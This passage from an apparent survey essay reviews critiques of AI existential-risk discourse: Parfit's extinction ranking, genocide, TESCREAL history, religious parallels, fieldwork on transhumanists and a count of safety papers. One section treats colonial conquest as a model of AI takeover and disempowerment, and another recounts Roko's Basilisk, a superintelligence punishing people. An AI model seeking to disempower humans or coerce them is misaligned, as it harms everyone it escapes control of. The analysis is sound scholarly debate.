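Hanson is right to reject the accusation of slavery. The passage doesn't propose force, and "disciplined" most naturally means that the residents would need patience. As for his question about whiteness, Mitchell and Chaudhury object to rebuilding existing power structures, which people of any colour could do. In Hanson's plan, foragers are valuable because they could begin the return to industry. He doesn't ask whether they would want to, or whether a world of foragers might be worth having for its own sake. That criticism is fair, but the accusation of slavery makes it easy to ignore.

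### Parfit's three outcomes

The ranking that critics find most objectionable comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Near the end of a long book on ethics, Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. For a population of 8 billion, the numbers are:

| Outcome | Deaths | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
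| Peace | 0 | 8 billion |
| War that kills 99% | 7.92 billion | 80 million |
| War that kills 100% | 8 billion | 0 |

Each outcome is worse than the one before it. Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater, and says that most people choose the first. They are right if only deaths among people now alive matter, because the first step kills 7.92 billion people, and the second kills another 80 million, a ratio of 99 to 1.

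Parfit thinks the second difference is "very much greater". The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a single day, he writes, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. Eighty million survivors could rebuild and have descendants for the rest of that history, but extinction would end it. On Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, the second difference would be more than a million times the first.

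Mitchell and Chaudhury object to choices like starting the count at civilisation, because it leaves out most of the time that people have existed. The choice makes little difference to the argument, though, since counting from the origin of the species some 300,000 years ago would lengthen the past from a fraction of a second to about 26 seconds.

A more important assumption is that the survivors' descendants would eventually restore the population to about what it would have been without the war. If the population instead stayed at 1% of that level for ever, the 99% war would also destroy 99% of future lives, and the first difference would again be 99 times the second. If lives simply add up, Parfit's ranking holds only if the survivors and their descendants would make up more than half of all the people who would otherwise have lived. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) conclude in *Is Existential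 Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that, in standard population models, preventing extinction is not uniquely cost-effective even for someone who cares equally about all generations.

Parfit argued partly from the sum of happiness, but he thought his ranking would also appeal to people who care most about science, art and progress towards "a wholly just world-wide community", because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie ahead. His critics also want a just world, and extinction would end the attempt to build one.

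### Extinction and genocide

Critics argue that this way of thinking treats genocide as a lesser matter. Joshua Schuster, writing in CAPAS's *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, calls methods inspired by Bostrom "unnecessarily callous" towards historical mass violence, because Bostrom classes genocides as catastrophes but not as existential risks. Colebrook makes a similar complaint in a remark about "merely" genocide.

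The complaint conflates the claim that extinction is worse than genocide with the claim that genocide is unimportant. The first claim is almost impossible to deny, since an event that killed everyone would destroy every people at once. But it doesn't imply the second, just as the fact that two murders are worse than one doesn't make one murder unimportant.

Parfit's text supports only the first claim. He says that the destruction of humanity would be much worse than most people think, but this doesn't make a war that kills 99% of people any less bad in his view. Elsewhere in the book, he imagines a disease that makes nearly everyone sterile. French scientists can produce only enough of the antidote for France, so all other nations die out. One theory of value implies that this would be an improvement, because the French have the best lives and the average quality of life would rise if only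 they survived. Parfit calls that conclusion absurd and rejects the theory.

Bostrom is harder to defend. In the 2002 paper that defined existential risk, he wrote that even the worst disasters so far, among them the two world wars and smallpox, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He acknowledged that they were tragic for the people immediately affected, but said they had neither significantly changed how much people suffer or enjoy life overall nor settled what eventually becomes of humanity. Heather Davis and Zoe Todd, whom Whyte quotes, put the number of Indigenous deaths in the Americas at 50 million. By a common estimate, about half a billion people were alive in 1500, so this was a tenth of humanity, the threshold Grey and Segerie use for a global catastrophe. It is also hard to believe that the conquest of two continents had no lasting effect on humanity's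 future. Bostrom didn't write that genocide is unimportant, but a reader could easily think he meant that.

The charge of callousness is strongest when such rankings are used to set priorities. By Bostrom's arithmetic, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be better than preventing a disaster certain to kill 50 million people. The risk researchers Shulman and Thornley say in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would have governments reduce existential risk even if this required extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes. *Democratising Risk*, also written from within the field, objects that the field's historically dominant approach relies on moral views too unrepresentative to guide decisions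 for everyone. The present-day version of the priority premise avoids the overshoot, since a life lost to genocide counts as much as a life lost to AI.

Counting deaths alone misses part of what makes some disasters worse than others. If one disaster killed a million people at random across the world and another killed all million speakers of a language, the death tolls would be equal, but the second would also end a people, along with whatever its later generations would have said and made. Risk researchers who think extinction is worse than the deaths it involves usually appeal to similar losses, such as unfinished projects and art and knowledge that will never exist. By the same reasoning, genocide is worse than the deaths it involves. Parfit's argument can therefore help critics explain one of the special wrongs of genocide, even though they take it to belittle genocide.

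### Who may warn of the end

Joe Davidson, a sociologist, argues in *The Apocalypse from Below* (2024) that people need not stop talking about the end of the world, even if such talk tends to hide past endings. He accepts that it can be authoritarian, because there is little to debate if history can go only one way. To assess movements that warn of the end, he draws on just war theory, which judges a war by its causes and conduct as well as its consequences. He thinks the social position of a movement's members is an overlooked part of its cause.

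An apocalypse "from below" is one imagined by people whom the existing order shuts out. Davidson thinks such people can become equals only if that order ends, so a story about its end describes their situation accurately and lets them hope for something else. In W. E. B. Du Bois's story "The Comet", a Black man named Jim survives the destruction of New York and can at last eat in an expensive, formerly segregated hotel.

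An apocalypse "from above" does the reverse, making people who have choices look as if they have none. Davidson's examples include Silicon Valley billionaires who say the only way to survive dangers such as nuclear war or misaligned AI is to escape to a bunker or a space colony. The description doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to use powers they already have.

Davidson offers his distinction as a way of judging movements, not as a test of forecasts. He criticises white environmentalists in rich countries for speaking for all humanity about the climate, but he regards the climate disaster as real. A warning about AI could likewise come from above and still be correct.

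He goes too far when he says that even a prediction of human extinction through nuclear war refers to the end of a particular world. A war that killed everyone would end every world. So would extinction by AI, which, as Torres's Truthdig article notes, would reach people in the Amazon rainforest and northern Siberia. If the danger is literal extinction, the answer to Mitchell and Chaudhury's question is that everyone's world would end. Their question matters more for Bostrom's wider definition, under which a world can end because it fails to become posthuman.

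Chipato and Chandler (2023), in *After the end of the world?*, question the hopeful half of the decolonial argument, in which writers, among them Mitchell and Chaudhury, look for better futures in the ways of life of people whom the modern world excluded. They object that this turns the victims of colonialism into everyone's saviours and treats the catastrophe as over. Celebrating people's skill at living in the ruins, they argue, can become a way of leaving them there. They point out that Marx wanted to abolish the conditions that produced working-class culture and did not romanticise it.

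They call such hopes "salvific", much as Csicsery-Ronay found a salvation story in Haraway. Their proposal, the "Black Horizon", is to dismantle a world built on hostility to Black people before imagining what should replace it. This avoids promises that nobody can keep. But anyone who wants to end an unjust order needs people to outlive it, and the proposal gives little help in deciding what to protect in the meantime.

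### Colonisation as a model of AI takeover

Critics usually cite colonial history against existential-risk discourse, but it is also evidence for the power premise, because many societies lost control of their future to a more powerful one. Whyte says his ancestors would see in the present a people with "dramatically curtailed collective agency", which is close to a definition of disempowerment. The Anishinaabe are still here and have their own governments, but Whyte reports that they have worse health and less wealth than their neighbours, and less ability to protect their environment or win political representation. Settlers caused this partly through laws and property claims, so the process resembles gradual disempowerment at least as much as a sudden takeover.

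In a 2020 essay on the conquerors Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, the risk researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that small forces had taken over large regions without an overwhelming advantage in technology. Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the "AI 2027" scenario, suggested that an AI might not need one either.

Schuster and Woods come close to the same lesson in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*. They warn that unequal access to a new technology could let some people permanently dominate everyone else, and they fault Bostrom for ignoring the long history of violence by those who passed for more intelligent. But the rulers they fear are human, which is arguably the closer parallel to colonial conquest, since the conquerors were people with ships and guns. This parallel supports worries about misuse of AI more directly than worries about misalignment.

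Colonial history can't show that AI systems will become capable enough to disempower humanity, or that they will have the wrong aims. In Carlsmith's table, it bears mainly on the step from serious damage to permanent disempowerment, where it is a reason not to assign a very low probability. Even there, famous conquests are a biased sample, because failed ones are easier to forget. Disease, rather than strategy, caused much of the death in the Americas. Many colonies later regained their independence, so losing control was not always permanent.

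Other differences make AI look worse. Conquerors needed local allies, food and labour, which gave the people they ruled some bargaining power. An AI that could run its own mines and power stations would need none of these. Critics such as Las Casas could also argue with the conquerors on their own terms because they shared a religion, and nobody knows whether critics could argue this way with an AI that had the wrong aims.

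Anyone who uses the colonisation of the Potawatomi to show why losing control to AI would be a catastrophe for humanity also has to accept that colonisation was a catastrophe for the Potawatomi. It is therefore wrong to call it a "ripple".

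## Intellectual history: religion, transhumanism and eugenics behind the idea

Scholars give very different accounts of how people came to believe that machines could take away everyone's control of their future. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, traces popular ideas about superintelligence to Jewish and Christian prophecy. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres trace the race to build it to eugenics. The historian Thomas Moynihan thinks that people could imagine human extinction only once they had stopped trusting in prophecy. These accounts mostly explain different beliefs, so they conflict less than they seem to.

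### Apocalyptic AI

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, studied popular science books about robots and AI, chiefly those of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both predict that machines will soon far surpass human minds, and that people will join them by uploading, or copying their minds into machines. Geraci compared these predictions with ancient texts, including the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul and the Jewish works 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. The middle columns below list the parallels he found, which *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes more fully. The last column adds the standard case for comparison.

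| | Ancient apocalypse | Moravec and Kurzweil | Standard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What divides the world | Good and evil | Mind and body | Nothing comparable |
| What is wrong with life now | Evil makes good people suffer | People learn slowly, forget and die | Nothing in particular |
| What comes next | God's kingdom | A virtual world of intelligent machines | Possibly a catastrophe |
| Who can live there | People with glorified, angelic bodies | Uploaded minds | Perhaps nobody |
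| Why it will happen | God has planned it | Evolution and accelerating progress lead there | It need not happen |

Some of the parallels with Christian apocalypticism are close. Moravec expects robots to give people a comfortable tribal life, which Geraci likens to Eden, before uploaded minds leave biology behind. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, compare these two stages to the thousand-year reign of Jesus on Earth and the New Jerusalem that follows it. Moravec and Kurzweil also hope to resurrect the dead by simulating them. Kurzweil himself uses religious language, calling his work a "spiritual quest" and writing of the need for a new religion.

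Geraci is less convincing about how the ideas spread. He says beliefs like Kurzweil's result from pervasive Judaeo-Christian ones, but two stories can have the same structure without one having caused the other. The clearest link he gives is through science fiction. Arthur C. Clarke's work influenced Moravec, who first published his argument in the magazine *Analog* in 1978.

Geraci's comparison with Japan is better evidence that religious background matters. Shinto finds sacred power in objects as well as living things, and priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Geraci concludes that people can give robots a religious meaning without hoping to escape their bodies. The comparison helps explain what people want from robots, but it doesn't show whether robots could get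 out of control.

Ali (2019) criticised Geraci's history for leaving out race and colonialism, and Geraci and Robinson welcomed the criticism as important for their whole field.

Geraci studied promises of salvation much more than warnings of doom, which is the larger limitation in applying his work to the debate about catastrophe. The standard case for AI catastrophe shares little with Moravec and Kurzweil beyond the expectation that machines will outperform people. By 2019, Geraci and Robinson noted that many people interpreted AI with human extinction in mind.

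### Failed prophecies as evidence

Geraci sometimes treats the resemblance between AI predictions and religious apocalypticism as evidence against the predictions. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci says that the parallels "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines", because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. Thelot applies the same reasoning to warnings about AI. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 dates on which someone expected the apocalypse, and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

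A record of failure is a fair reason for suspicion, but this one is biased. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction on any list will have failed. The list also mixes predictions worked out from scripture with predictions extrapolated from measurements. Both kinds could be wrong, but the failures of the first are little evidence against the second. Geraci grants that measured progress is more promising evidence than a vision in the night.

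In 2018 he argued that Moravec's future looked hardly closer than in the 1980s, and that automatic email replies were a long way from godlike machines. That was reasonable then, but the growth in METR's time horizons has since made his argument about machine ability out of date, though not his argument about uploading.

Thelot also fits AI warnings to a template with six stages: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot illustrates the threat with an approaching asteroid and the rescue with scientists who divert it at the last second. But asteroids do hit the Earth, and it would make sense to divert one. Because the template fits this real danger so well, it can't be much help in identifying imaginary ones.

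### From eugenics to the race for AGI

In 2024 Gebru and Torres published a paper in the journal *First Monday* that gave a name, TESCREAL (pronounced "tess-cree-all"), to seven overlapping movements:

- **Transhumanism** is the oldest of the seven and, for Torres, the backbone of the bundle.
- **Extropianism**, organised from 1988, was an early transhumanist movement that hoped for boundless expansion through technology and free markets.
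- **Singularitarianism** expects self-improving AI to bring change too fast to comprehend.
- **Cosmism**, in the modern form that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave it in 2010, wants AIs and uploaded minds to spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- **Rationalism** is a community, centred on the website LessWrong, that tries to improve human reasoning.
- **Effective altruism** tries to do the most good possible with limited resources, using evidence and calculation.
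- **Longtermism** is the newest and grew out of effective altruism.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, gives the paper's main claim: the values behind much of the drive for AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and its prejudices remain widespread in the movement. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that Gebru and Torres used writings by leading figures, investigative journalism about projects and money, and existing histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an unofficial digest of the paper, dates the main steps:

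1. Francis Galton argued in 1869 that ability is inherited, and coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock. California forcibly sterilised people it judged unfit from 1909 to 1979.
2. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. From 1959 to 1962 he was president of the British Eugenics Society.
3. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both involved in the early Extropian movement.
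4. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and in 2003 Bostrom published the estimates of future population that later supported longtermism.
5. People from these circles helped to start or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The later steps have the best evidence, because they consist of meetings and payments. Konstantinou writes in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that Shane Legg first took superintelligence seriously after hearing a talk by Yudkowsky. Legg later co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis. At a party in 2010, Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, who put in $2.25 million and became the company's first major backer. According to Globaia, Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, $500 million of it from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later turned out to have committed an enormous fraud.

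The most important thing the TESCREAL history establishes is the link between people who warn about AI and the companies that build it, which is awkward for risk researchers whatever they think of eugenics. Sam Altman once joked that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. If people who warn about a technology also help to start the companies that build it, their warnings may have made the danger worse. But the warnings could have increased the danger only if it is real, so this effect would not show that the belief in it is false.

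Shared funding is weaker evidence of shared motives, because an investor can fund an AI company to save the world, to get rich, or both. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres grants that Microsoft and Google are after profit but thinks the TESCREAL ideologies are just as necessary to explain the AI race. That seems more plausible for the founding of the AI companies than for the hundreds of billions of dollars investors have since committed.

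### The step from Huxley to the transhumanists

The link to eugenics depends heavily on Huxley. He was a committed eugenicist, and the University of Fribourg notes that he went on promoting eugenics after the Second World War. But his involvement alone does not make a movement eugenic, since he was also a founding member of the World Wildlife Fund and the first president of the British Humanist Association. A historian needs evidence that the ideas themselves passed from him to later transhumanists, and Gebru and Torres rely more on resemblance. Huxley wanted the species to "transcend itself", as transhumanists do, but More largely shaped what "transhumanism" means today. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as to eugenics.

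There is more direct evidence that some members have thought like eugenicists. In 1996 Bostrom wrote on the Extropians' mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Torres, who found the email, says Bostrom apologised for a racial slur in it but did not take back the claim. In the 2002 paper that defined existential risk, Bostrom considered whether less intellectual people might have so many children that humanity evolved into a "less brainy but more fertile species". Galton's followers had the same fear. Critics who quote the passage seldom mention that Bostrom then said evolution works too slowly for this to matter.

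Torres calls transhumanism "liberal eugenics" because parents and patients would choose the enhancements themselves. Whether it still counts as eugenics depends partly on how the word is defined. A voluntary programme would exclude forced sterilisation, which was among the worst things eugenicists did, but it could still involve ranking people by intelligence, a habit that Wynter's account of "Man2" was meant to explain.

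Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. Engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do, but AGI is meant to do any job, and its builders do not agree on what it is. Gebru and Torres therefore conclude in the paper's abstract, quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that nobody can adequately test AGI for safety. Yudkowsky and Soares would reach a similar conclusion from the aims premise. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with limited, well-defined purposes instead, which is compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed ban on superintelligence.

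### Is the bundle one creed?

The most detailed published reply is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's article in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan accepts part of the diagnosis. Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen expects it to be the most beneficial invention in history, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything but would seem to a medieval peasant to share a belief in elections and free speech.

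People in a debate can share some assumptions without all holding the same creed. Brennan points out that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Torres's definitions blur this distinction. The Truthdig article first describes a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone linked to more than one part of it. A person who donates to malaria charities and reads LessWrong could meet the second definition while rejecting most of what the first requires.

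Torres's deeper worry is what people might do to bring about a future with astronomical numbers of people in it. If the goal is paradise, it is hard to say what would be ruled out. Brennan replies that moral philosophers often discuss repugnant thought experiments without acting on them, and that effective altruists call refusing to follow an argument to a terrible conclusion "getting off the crazy train". Brennan admits that effective altruists find it hard to give a principled account of where to get off. Torres therefore still has a point, since people with poor judgment may not stop if only good sense restrains them.

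Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts, because anyone who believes AI might kill everybody within 30 years will worry about it, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This is true if the risk is large, but not if it is so small that the case for prioritizing it depends on counting future people.

Konstantinou, who teaches English at the University of Maryland, treats these questions separately. He rejects transhumanism. He also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to infer that an AI that seeks power would seek as much as it could get. He writes that wanting to cross the street does not make him want to conquer the city. But he thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares, and his greatest fear is that a few executives, investors and military leaders will align powerful AI with their own interests.

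He also recalls in his essay that in 1998 Yudkowsky was close to being a successionist, and wrote, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". Yudkowsky later decided that a superintelligence would kill everyone unless somebody worked out how to give it safe aims. He was a transhumanist before and after, so transhumanism can't be what changed his mind, though it may explain why he was thinking about superintelligence at all.

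### Extinction as a break with apocalypse

Moynihan challenges the assumption that fear of extinction is a modern version of the Last Judgement. His *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* restates the argument of his 2020 history of the idea of extinction. In an apocalypse, he argues, the moral order of the universe triumphs and history turns out to have had a point. After extinction, the universe carries on without anyone who cares about right and wrong, and nothing in nature works to bring such beings back. As he puts it, "apocalypse secures a sense of an ending, extinction heralds only the ending of sense". On this account, people could not seriously fear extinction until they gave up the idea that the universe guarantees a meaningful end.

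Torres (2026) similarly writes in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* that for most of Western history virtually everyone thought humanity was indestructible. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes believed that all humans would one day disappear, but only until the next cosmic cycle brought them back. Once Christianity had spread in the fourth and fifth centuries, even a temporary disappearance became almost unthinkable, because Christians believed that people had immortal souls and a part in God's plan.

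That confidence weakened in the nineteenth century. The eruption of Mount Tambora led to a year without a summer, and in 1816 Lord Byron wrote "Darkness", a poem about a world without people. Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* followed in 1826. In the early 1850s physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics and saw that it would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. In 1903 Bertrand Russell lamented that everything humans had achieved would one day lie under "the debris of a universe in ruins".

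Torres calls this an "existential mood", a public mood that arises from the answers people take for granted to questions such as whether extinction is possible, how likely it is and what could cause it. Such a mood is not necessarily irrational. Russell's gloom had a basis in physics, and a discovery can spread a mood through a whole culture.

Moynihan stresses the loss of a moral guarantee, while Torres focuses more on how people thought extinction could happen. They agree that Christianity held back the idea of extinction, which makes it hard to see the fear of it as simply a Christian inheritance. Torres can answer that the TESCREAL account is mainly about the hope of utopia, and that the fear came later, when some of the people who held that hope began to suspect that their plan would backfire. In that case, the hope would come from religion and the idea of extinction mostly from science.

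If inherited stories can distort people's sense of danger, they can make people too calm as well as too frightened. This history therefore also challenges people who feel sure that humanity will survive. For some 1,500 years most Europeans felt sure of it too, and they would have felt just as sure with a giant asteroid on its way.

Moynihan, who wrote the essay as a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, no longer thinks the break with religion was clean. He compares debates about unaligned superintelligence to late medieval debates about God's power. Theologians such as William of Ockham distinguished the ways God had chosen to act from the far larger range of things God could do, and people found that larger range frightening. He also sees a resemblance between the promised millennium and the hope that an aligned superintelligence would settle every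 human question. He suspects that he fell into this way of thinking himself at the end of his own book.

Moynihan uses a dispute between two German philosophers to explain how a sound idea can take on a religious role. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern belief in progress was Christian hope in disguise, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea of progress was new and grew out of people's experience of accumulating discoveries. In his view, it went wrong when people used it to answer questions that Christianity had taught them to ask, such as what history is for. Moynihan suggests that something similar may be happening to the idea of existential risk. He would aim for a world that is "survivable rather than solved", keeping the effort to prevent catastrophe but giving up the search for a final answer.

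### When an origin discredits a belief

Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring shape of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists believe benzene is a ring because later evidence confirmed it.

A debunking argument is more rigorous, because it has to show that people would have come to hold the belief whether or not it was true. Two made-up examples show how much whether the argument succeeds depends on what else supports the belief.

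Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, then raises it to 5% after hearing many eminent people warn of one. That is reasonable only if they think such warnings are about five times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not. If they then become convinced that a culture full of apocalyptic stories would have produced the same warnings either way, the warnings no longer count as evidence and the estimate returns to 1%. It doesn't fall to zero, because the original 1% never depended on the warnings.

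Someone else reaches 5% by studying how AI systems behave, and only afterwards notices that the danger sounds like the Book of Revelation. Suppose that people tell apocalyptic-sounding stories about 90% of unreal dangers and 80% of real ones. Out of 1,000 dangers that each have a 5% chance of being real, about 50 will be real, and 40 of those will come with such a story. So will 855 of the 950 unreal ones. The chance that a danger with an apocalyptic story is real is therefore

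40 / (40 + 855) ≈ 4.5%.

The resemblance to apocalyptic stories is only slight evidence against the danger. For it to lower the estimate from 5% to 1%, unreal dangers would have to attract such stories more than five times as often as real ones. Even if every unreal danger attracted one, fewer than one in five real dangers could. That is hard to believe, because nuclear weapons are a real danger and have attracted many.

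Most people are somewhere between these two cases. Anyone who can't judge the technical evidence, and believes in the danger because Hinton or Christiano does, has good reason to ask whether such people would be worried even without that evidence. The evidence itself may not be fully independent, since researchers who grew up with a story may look for signs of it. Carlsmith's percentages are personal judgements, and a shared background could bias all of them in the same direction. METR's time horizons are less exposed to this bias, because a model either completes a task or fails, whatever the tester believes about existential risk.

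Value judgements are even more vulnerable to criticism of their origins, because no experiment could show that remaining merely human for ever would be a catastrophe for humanity. Someone who believes this because of a tradition that runs through Kurzweil or Huxley has to defend it by argument. The histories by Geraci and by Gebru and Torres therefore weaken Bostrom's wide definition of existential risk more than they weaken the claim that AI might kill the people alive today.

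## Fieldwork and counts of papers: how AI safety researchers define harm

In 2016 the anthropologist Beth Singler went to a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university to see at first hand what people were doing with these ideas. A philosophical society founded by undergraduates had organised it. Most of the fifty or sixty people there were young white men studying philosophy, science or engineering. Singler joined the discussion group for newcomers.

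The harm that concerned the speakers was suffering. One of them, whom Singler calls E, spoke of "a strong ethical imperative to eliminate unpleasant experiences in sentient beings" and hoped that technology would make people happier from birth. The audience brought up *Brave New World*, where a drug keeps the lower classes content. E answered that low moods go with submission, so happier citizens would be more active and harder to dominate. The discussion then turned to posthumans leaving Earth, which the speakers treated as disposable. When Singler suggested that the society's search for one ultimate ethical truth sounded like religious talk about God, people in her group strongly denied it.

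Her second case is LessWrong, the rationalist forum, which she observed without posting. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare would have to punish anyone who had heard of the possibility and not helped to build it. It might torture simulated copies of people who had died long before. The idea became known as Roko's Basilisk, after the mythical creature that harms anyone who sees it, because knowing about the machine supposedly put a person in danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, banned the topic and said the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers.

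Singler calls the conference's mood existential hope and the forum thread's existential despair, and argues that anxiety underlies both. She explains this fear by adapting the anthropologist Mary Douglas's account of dirt as "matter out of place". Singler argues that AI disturbs people because it is "mind out of place", a mind where they don't expect one. She also stresses that these stories are calls to action. E told the audience to do more than write journal articles, and critics of the Basilisk suspected it was a ploy to raise money for AI research.

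Roko's Basilisk is a poor guide to AI safety research, because the standard argument for AI risk involves no punishment and no simulations of dead people. Forum members noticed the religious parallels themselves. Some compared the idea to Pascal's wager, and others said they had met it as children in Sunday school. If both hope and despair count as signs of anxiety, it is hard to see what would show that someone was not anxious. Singler's fieldwork is good evidence that talk of superintelligence can move people deeply, but she chose her two cases for their contrast, so they can't show what most researchers think.

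In 2024 an artist who works with AI presented a related argument at CHI, a leading academic conference on how people use computers. Working from texts rather than observation or interviews, the artist argues that transhumanists tell a single story for all of humanity, in which AI takes everyone to a paradise of pure knowledge but also makes them obsolete. The artist traces this story to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Ray Kurzweil divides history into six epochs, in the last of which intelligence fills the universe. The two schemes match only after the artist groups the six epochs into three, and one could probably do the same with most histories of progress.

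The artist's better point is that transhumanists think about "humanity, not peoples". The artist offers an openly speculative alternative, which retells Genesis as the work of many gods, each tied to a particular people, and imagines many AIs built on different peoples' values. That would give more communities a say, but each would still need its AI to do what the community intended, so the aims premise would apply to all of them.

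### A community with its own institutions

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton examined how members of the AI safety field meet and produce knowledge through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

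Ahmed described the work in an interview on the podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. The team began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, through which Sam Bankman-Fried gave money to effective altruist and longtermist causes. Many of the people the team found had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from philosophy or physics. These people read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*. The community had its own funders, think tanks and polling organisations. Members posted research on web forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's work. In a linked study, the team asked people what working on alignment meant in practice.

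Starting from one effective altruist's fund was a sensible way to find the core of the movement, but it was less suited to finding safety researchers who reject the movement's ideas, because such a fund mostly supports people who share them. Shared values and methods aren't a fault, since climate scientists have them too.

The more serious worry is how members check one another. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of conduct for the field, draws on Ahmed and her colleagues' account of a small group that relies heavily on trust and reputation and has an outsized influence on policy. The code would require researchers to share their work publicly so that outsiders could challenge it. That would help with factual errors but might do less about a shared idea of harm. If nearly everyone learned what counts as a catastrophe from the same few books, their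 agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### Three predictions from Wynter

Fieldwork can show how a definition of harm spreads through a group, but not how common it is across a research field. To measure that, Silva and Oduro turned Wynter's theory of "Man" into three predictions about published papers and said what result would contradict each one. If safety researchers treat one kind of human as the whole species, racial harm should fall outside what they call safety.

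| | Prediction | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Research on racial harm stays out of the conferences where safety research appears | It rises at machine-learning and language conferences alongside safety |
| Evidence | Safety researchers rely on tests of models | They use evidence from people, systems in use and audits nearly as often as ethics researchers |
| Words | Authors describe racial harm as bias | They describe it as a safety problem |

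Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing. The other three cover ethics and society and are much smaller, with 2.5% of the papers between them. The sorting took two stages:

1. A cheap language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, put every paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability, or everything else. When unsure, it had instructions to choose ethics or safety, because a paper dropped at this stage was lost for good. It kept 8,374 papers.
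2. Another version of the model worked through those papers with a much longer prompt. It removed papers in which ethics or safety was only a side issue, then recorded each remaining paper's topic, methods and evidence, and whether the abstract mentioned harm to people or race. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from a different family, Gemma 4, repeat both stages on samples. Simple agreement can be misleading here. If two models both say yes to most papers, they will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

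κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The models agreed 85% of the time on whether an abstract mentions harm to people. Chance alone would have produced about 50%, so kappa was 0.35/0.50 = 0.70, which is good. They also agreed 85% of the time on whether ethics or safety was central enough for a paper to stay in the study. But most papers passed, so chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement, and kappa was only 0.46. Kappa was 0.91 for whether an abstract names Black communities.

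One author then judged the 131 cases where the models disagreed and sided with the original label in 73% of them. Nobody checked the cases where the models agreed, so any mistakes the models shared are still in the data.

### What the papers contain

Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 papers in 2025, or 6.4%. It overtook ethics, which stayed between 5% and 7%. The two fields differ sharply in what their abstracts mention:

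| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Mention harm to people | 11% | 78% |
| Use automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Use evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Make race a central or substantial topic | 2 papers | 252 papers |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 papers | 77 papers (1.8%) |

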